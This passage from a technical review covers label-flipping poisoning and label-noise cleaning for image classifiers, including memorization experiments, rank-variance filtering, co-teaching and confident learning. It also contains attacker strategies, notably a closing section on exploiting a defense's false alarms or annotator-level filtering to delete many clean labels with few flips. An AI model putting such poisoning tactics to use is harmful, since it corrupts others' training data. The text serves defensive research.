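Feldman's argument extends to labels that may be wrong. Memorizing a lone example's label is still the best choice if that label is more likely than any other to be correct. If the example has many similar neighbors, the model can infer the correct label from them, and memorizing a wrong one may do harm. Label cleaning therefore has the most evidence in crowded parts of the data and very little in the tail. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, describes mislabeled examples and useful members of rare subpopulations as statistically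 indistinguishable during training.

An attacker has limited influence when flipping the label of a lone example. The flip is almost impossible to detect, but it affects only about one in every *n* future inputs.

### Experiments that removed memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images using the memorization score, which is high when a network can predict an example's label only after training on it. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on samples of ImageNet. Each image was in some samples and missing from others, so they could use the same networks to score every image. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

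About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but as a group the memorized images helped accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though they included many outliers and mislabeled examples.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, of which 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained:

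| Test images | Trained on everything | Trained without the paired images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Nearly all of the loss was on those 888 images, as the theory predicts, but the experiment probably overstates the harm from removal. The pairs with an influence above 0.4, fewer than a fifth of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which would seldom occur in use. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images for their effect on this test set, so the loss would probably be smaller on a new one. The ImageNet comparison avoids that second problem because its images were selected by memorization alone.

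*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data sets and notes that memorizing errors may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

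Feldman and Zhang limit their explanation to data with mostly correct labels. A defender has such data when the attacker can flip only a few labels, so the case for keeping unusual examples is strongest when correct labels flagged by mistake most outnumber flipped ones.

"Hard" can also mean different things. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) compared memorization scores on CIFAR-100 with three common measures of difficulty: the size of an example's gradient early in training, the size of the network's prediction error, and how often the network forgets an example it had learned. Memorization scores did not correlate with any of the three. A filter that spares examples with a high difficulty score may still delete others the model needs to memorize.

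### How several small networks can help

In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh study the opposite practice, in which developers who want to train on less data keep the examples with the highest losses because a network learns little from images it already gets right. Flipped labels also produce high losses. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, training on the quarter of the data with the largest prediction errors gave 27.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter.

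In the test described earlier, keeping only the examples with the lowest losses gave a clean but uninformative selection. Doing so removes both the examples with flipped labels and the correctly labeled images near class boundaries, from which a network learns where one class ends and another begins.

Their solution relies on small networks disagreeing about ambiguous images more than about flipped labels:

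1. Train three small networks for 20 epochs on the data as it stands, flips included.
2. For each network, rank all *N* examples by loss, from 1/*N* for the easiest to 1 for the hardest.
3. Calculate how much each example's rank varies between networks, or use its average rank to find examples of middling difficulty.
4. Prefer the examples with high scores.

If $\rho_{ik}$ is the rank of example *i* under network *k* and $\bar\rho_i$ is its average over *K* networks, the two scores are

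$$\text{rank variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\rho_{ik} - \bar\rho_i)^2, \qquad \text{total rank variance} = \bar\rho_i(1-\bar\rho_i).$$

In the main experiment, keeping a quarter of the data means cutoffs of about 0.02 for rank variance and 0.24 for total rank variance.

| Example | Ranks | Rank variance | Total rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label, hard for all three networks | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
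| Correct label near a class boundary | 0.35, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| Correct label on an easy image | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Flipped label that one network finds easier | 0.50, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.056 | 0.14 |
| Correct label on a rare image, hard for all three | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Both scores keep the boundary image and drop the easy image and the ordinary flip. Rank variance also keeps the flip that is easier for one network, while total rank variance excludes it. Ranks matter because losses of 8, 10 and 12 differ a lot even though the example may be the hardest in the data set for all three networks. When Horváth and colleagues used the variance of the losses instead, more than half of the selected labels were wrong.

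The last row of the table shows that the method can't always distinguish a rare, correctly labeled image from one with a flipped label. Networks disagree about ambiguous images, but they may all be equally wrong about a rare image, which then gets the same scores as a mislabeled one. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem that Feldman described.

### Gains under noise and losses without it

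These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 when each rule kept a quarter of the data. The last column shows the accuracies after flipping the labels of the 25% of examples with the largest gradients under a separate network. Every run used the same number of training steps.

| Examples kept | No flips | 10% random flips | 25% large-gradient flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 87.8% | 74.9% |
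| Random quarter | 87.8% | 81.8% | 74.7% |
| Largest prediction errors | 83.6% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Highest rank variance | 87.3% | 86.0% | 81.9% |
| Highest total rank variance | 86.4% | 87.1% | 85.9% |

Filtering by total rank variance did 11 points better than training on all the data when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With 10% of labels flipped at random, it did slightly worse than not filtering, because the benefit of removing flipped labels didn't make up for losing so much data.

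A defender would rarely discard three-quarters of a data set. When Horváth and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels by gradient size and kept three-quarters of the data, total rank variance reached 90.6%. An older rule that tends to keep easy examples reached 89.5%, and training on all the data gave 86.6%. Most of the gain at this setting came from removing flipped labels, and distinguishing hard examples from wrong ones added about one percentage point.

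They also tried keeping every example but varying how often the network trains on each one. Examples with zero rank variance came up about an eleventh as often as usual, with their loss multiplied by 11. This should leave the average training step unchanged, but the network memorized far fewer flipped labels. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, chosen by gradient size, the network memorized 15% of the flips instead of 94%. Their tentative explanation is that a network has to train on a wrong label repeatedly before memorizing it.

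| Labels flipped | Ordinary sampling | Sampling by rank variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| 10%, random | 87.8% | 90.4% |
| 25%, random | 77.7% | 87.0% |
| 10%, largest gradients | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| 25%, largest gradients | 74.9% | 84.5% |

Ordinary training achieved part of this gain when stopped at its best epoch. It came within 1.6 to 2.9 points of the new method on flipped data, but choosing that epoch required the test set.

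The first row shows that the method loses 1.2 points when there is no attack. Linear interpolation between the results at 0% and 10% suggests that it neither helps nor hurts when about 3% of labels are wrong, and that it would lose about a point at 0.5%. This estimate is rough because the experiments didn't include flip rates in between.

A defender would therefore like to know the flip rate before deciding whether to clean. Horváth and colleagues suggest estimating it by counting the labels to which all three networks give a probability below one half. When 25% of the labels were wrong, this method estimated 23%, but 12% of the labels it counted were correct. At a flip rate of 0.5%, correct but hard examples would probably make up most of the count.

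### When doubtful labels are worth keeping

The Food-101 data set contains photographs of 101 dishes, and its training labels come with natural errors. Many of its images are ambiguous, so a label can look doubtful without being wrong. Horváth and colleagues kept half of the training images by each rule, first with the original labels and then after flipping another 25%:

| Images kept | Original labels | Another 25% flipped |
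|---|---|---|
| Random half | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| Largest prediction errors | 74.2% | 35.5% |
| Largest average margins | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Highest rank variance | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Highest total rank variance | 81.4% | 75.4% |

The rule that keeps the images with the largest margins favors those whose labels a network fits easily. It scored 4.9 points below a random half with the original labels and 4.9 points above it after the additional flips. In the original data, it cut the share of images that a separate network flagged as mislabeled from 25% to 7%, but most of the flagged images were probably difficult rather than mislabeled. Rank variance left the share at 25% and did no harm.

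### Flips chosen to cause disagreement

The obvious way to evade a rule based on disagreement is to flip the labels of images on which networks already disagree. Horváth and colleagues simulated this attack by training a substitute network on clean CIFAR-10 labels, then flipping the labels of the 25% of images whose margins fluctuated most during training. Keeping a quarter of the data, selected by total rank variance, still gave 83.8% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a random quarter. Sampling by rank variance gave 87.4%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary sampling.

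The attack failed because its flipped labels still disagreed with every network's predictions. When the researchers kept the quarter of examples with the largest prediction errors, 87% of them had flipped labels. An image that might be a cat or a dog is obviously mislabeled as "truck", so an attacker would probably do better by giving each ambiguous image its second most likely label.

Horváth and colleagues call this test a first attempt at evasion. They did not try an attacker who could see the small networks or plan flips around how those networks are trained. The method also assumes that wrong labels usually have higher losses than correct ones. BadLabel's flips are easy to learn, so they might get past the method even if the attacker doesn't adapt them to it.

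### Older ways to separate hard from wrong

Earlier methods were designed to make the same distinction using a single training run. The area under the margin, introduced in 2020, is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. A wrong label tends to have a low average because training on similar images keeps raising the network's score for another class. The margin-based rule in the Food-101 test uses this measure.

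Dataset cartography, from the same year, plots each example by the network's average confidence in its label and by how much that confidence varies between epochs. Varying confidence suggests that the example is ambiguous, and consistently low confidence suggests that its label is wrong. Rank variance uses nearly the same idea but measures variation between networks rather than between epochs.

Second-split forgetting, introduced in 2022, comes closest to separating rare examples from mislabeled ones. It trains a network on half of the data, then continues training on only the other half. Networks tend to forget wrong labels from the first half quickly and rare examples more slowly, presumably because a rare correct label conflicts less with the patterns in the second half. If both halves contain the same consistent pattern of flipped labels, the flips in the first half would not conflict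 with the second half either, so the network might remember them.

Newer defenses tend to compare several networks or use features learned elsewhere, such as DINOv2's. But the older scores still win in some conditions. Horváth and colleagues also tested human labels for CIFAR-10, again keeping a quarter of the images:

| Images kept | 9% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 83.4% | 62.3% |
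| Largest average margins | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Highest rank variance | 84.3% | 71.4% |
| Highest total rank variance | 86.5% | 66.8% |

When 40% of labels are wrong, keeping the easy examples is worth losing the correct but hard ones. Few attackers could flip that many labels, so the 9% column is a better guide for defenders.

### Rare classes

A rare class has few examples for a network to learn from, so its correct labels tend to look suspicious. This may be partly why Brodley and Friedl's majority filter removed nearly all the days with fires. *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (Hsu, Luo and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem in retinal photographs used to decide which patients to refer to a specialist for possible glaucoma.

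Co-teaching can make a class imbalance worse. Early in training, both networks have lower losses on the common class, so each selects mostly common examples for the other. A class that makes up 1% of the data has only about one example in a batch of 128. If the 26 examples with the highest losses are dropped, that example may be dropped every time, and the network never learns the class well enough to lower its loss. Setting a quota for each class doesn't work well in such small batches.

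Cross-validation has a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of 70,000 images and tested them on images that three specialists had labeled. The models correctly classified 90% and 91% of the patients who didn't need a referral, but only 45% and 43% of those who did. Suppose 236 of every 1,000 patients need a referral, as in the training labels, and a filter keeps only the labels that match its model's predictions. If the model had similar accuracy and every label were correct, the filter would keep about 104 of the 236 and 691 of the other 764. The share needing a referral would fall from 24% to 13%.

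They solve this by ranking the two groups separately and keeping the same proportion of each. Each example's quality score is the model's highest class probability, made negative if the model and the label disagree about referral. Training only on high-scoring labels let them match the full data set's performance with about half as much labeling.

Removing the same proportion of every class preserves the class balance but can leave many flipped labels in place. If an attacker relabels 1,500 CIFAR-10 images as "deer", the dataset has 6,500 images with that label, of which 5,000 are real deer. A defender who deletes the most suspicious 6% of every class removes 3,000 images, but only 390 labeled "deer". Even a perfect ranking would leave 1,110 flips, and FLIP reaches a 99.4% success rate with only 1,000.

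The alternative is to delete more from the classes where more labels are wrong. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues, 2024) does this for images that can have several labels, such as photographs of sewer pipes with more than one defect. Ordinary co-teaching did only slightly better than no defense when correct labels were removed and wrong ones added in equal numbers within each class. The paper's version of co-teaching gives each class *c* its own drop rate, $\tau_c = \alpha\varepsilon_c$, where $\varepsilon_c$ is the class's share of wrong labels and α is a setting. A defender would have to estimate those shares from data that the attacker has altered.

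Sometimes the defender knows which class contains the errors. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), the task is to distinguish real astronomical events from faults in telescope images. The training set combines 51,550 simulated events, which are correctly labeled by construction, with survey detections that are all labeled "bogus", although some are real. The paper adapts co-teaching to classes with different error rates and reports good results even when many of the "bogus" labels are wrong. A spam filter's developer might be in a similar position if users can mark messages as legitimate but only staff can mark them as spam. The developer could then leave the "spam" labels alone and avoid wrongly flagging any of them as errors.

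### Minority groups within a class

Removing hard examples can also hurt groups that have no label of their own. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting what a model can memorize will disproportionately affect under-represented groups, because the training data has fewer examples similar to theirs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider this problem in decisions about people. They assume that a biased decision-maker has changed some labels, turning deserved approvals into rejections for a disadvantaged group or the reverse for a privileged one. An attacker could make the same changes. Confident learning can be used to remove such labels, but a model often has low confidence in correct labels from the smaller group, so the method may discard correct examples of the people it was meant to help.

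Their version changes confident learning in two ways:

- It trains one model on each group and has both check the whole data set, removing an example if either model considers it mislabeled.
- It lowers the class thresholds by replacing each probability *x* in the average with $\log(1 + x + x^2/2)$ and then subtracting an allowance for uncertainty.

Suppose eight people labeled "approve" have a probability of 0.99 for that label, and two from the smaller group have 0.90. Those two fall below the ordinary threshold of 0.97. The new formula lowers the threshold to 0.89 before the allowance, so they reach it.

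However, lowering a threshold can cause correctly labeled people to be flagged. Confident learning flags someone labeled "approve" only if their predicted probability for "reject" reaches the "reject" threshold. A correctly approved applicant with a probability of 0.45 for "approve" and 0.55 for "reject" would not be flagged at a "reject" threshold of 0.60, but would be flagged at 0.54. Zhang and colleagues report that their method made the trained models fairer overall, so the benefits may outweigh such cases.

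### Removing, relabeling and down-weighting

A false alarm does different amounts of damage depending on what the defender does with it. Take ten similar photographs of dogs. In one case all the labels are correct and the defense wrongly flags six. In the other, an attacker has flipped six to "cat" and the defense flags exactly those. The table shows the total weight of the labels that remain:

| What the defender does | Six false alarms | Six real flips |
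|---|---|---|
| Removes the flagged examples | 4 dog, 0 cat | 4 dog, 0 cat |
| Swaps the flagged labels | 4 dog, 6 cat | 10 dog, 0 cat |
| Gives flagged examples a weight of 0.3 | 5.8 dog, 0 cat | 4 dog, 1.8 cat |

Relabeling gives the best result when the flags are right and the worst when they are wrong. Down-weighting does the least harm to hard examples, but a model that fits the remaining labels would still give real flips a 31% probability of "cat". If these ten were the only small dogs in the data and the defense flagged them all, removing them would leave the model to generalize to small dogs from other animals.

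Relabeling the examples flagged by the detector at the start of this section would increase the number of wrong labels from 1,500 to 2,575, even if it corrected every flip the detector caught, because it would give wrong labels to the 2,425 false alarms and leave the 150 missed flips in place. At a flip budget of 0.5%, the number would rise from 250 to about 2,510. Relabeling reduces the number of wrong labels only if the detector's precision is above 50%.

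Some data sets easily meet that condition. Hsu and colleagues asked a glaucoma specialist to relabel 1,277 images with low quality scores, without showing the specialist the original labels. The specialist agreed with the model rather than the original label on more than 85% of them. Most of those images had been labeled by only one person, on a task where experts often differ. By contrast, reviewers confirmed only 20% of the flagged labels in CIFAR-10's test set as errors, because nearly all the labels there were already correct.

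Chelouche and colleagues found that combining removal with relabeling worked better than removal alone. The method they build on changes a suspicious label only if the network has consistently predicted the same replacement over several epochs. This should prevent the relabeling of ambiguous images, but a network can be consistently wrong about a rare image.

DivideMix discards only the label and keeps the image, but this has a similar risk because the network's replacement label may well be wrong for a hard example.

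Down-weighting is harder to judge from these experiments. Sampling by rank variance shows flagged examples less often but gives them a larger weight each time, so it isn't ordinary down-weighting. Horváth and colleagues did not test the simpler version without the larger weights. A large network trained for long enough may also memorize a flipped label even at a weight of 0.3, in which case down-weighting would only delay the damage.

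### How an attacker can use false alarms

No published attack appears to target false alarms directly, but one that did could need fewer flips. Suppose an attacker wants most of the labels in a group of 100 small dogs to be "cat". Without a defense, this takes 51 flips. Now suppose the defense misses the flips and deletes 60% of the remaining correct labels, in both cases because the dogs resemble cats. After 29 flips, 71 correct labels remain, and the defense deletes all but about 28 of them. The attacker then has a majority with 29 flips instead of 51.

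The attacker can do even more damage if the defender judges whole sources of labels. Suppose the defender discards all labels from any annotator with more than 10% flagged. With the detector from the start of this section, an honest annotator who contributed 1,000 labels already has about 50 flagged. If the attacker can alter that annotator's stored labels, 59 flips push the total just past 100, and the defender throws away 941 correct labels, or about 16 per flip. An attacker could choose an annotator who specializes in a rare class or speaks a minority language, leaving few examples of that class or language in the remaining data.

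Some defenses also use an estimate of how many labels are wrong to decide how many examples to delete. SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples. An attacker who conspicuously flips 1,000 labels could therefore cause it to delete at least 500 clean examples, which would tend to be hard ones.

Having a person review flagged examples would prevent most of this loss, but it takes time. At a 0.5% flip budget, the reviewer would have to look at about 12 examples to find each flip. A quicker precaution is to check a random 50 of the flagged examples before deleting any. At 8% precision, only about four of the 50 would be mislabeled, so the defender should not delete the rest. An attacker could make the flagged list look more accurate by adding conspicuous flips elsewhere, so the defender should check each class and each annotator separately.
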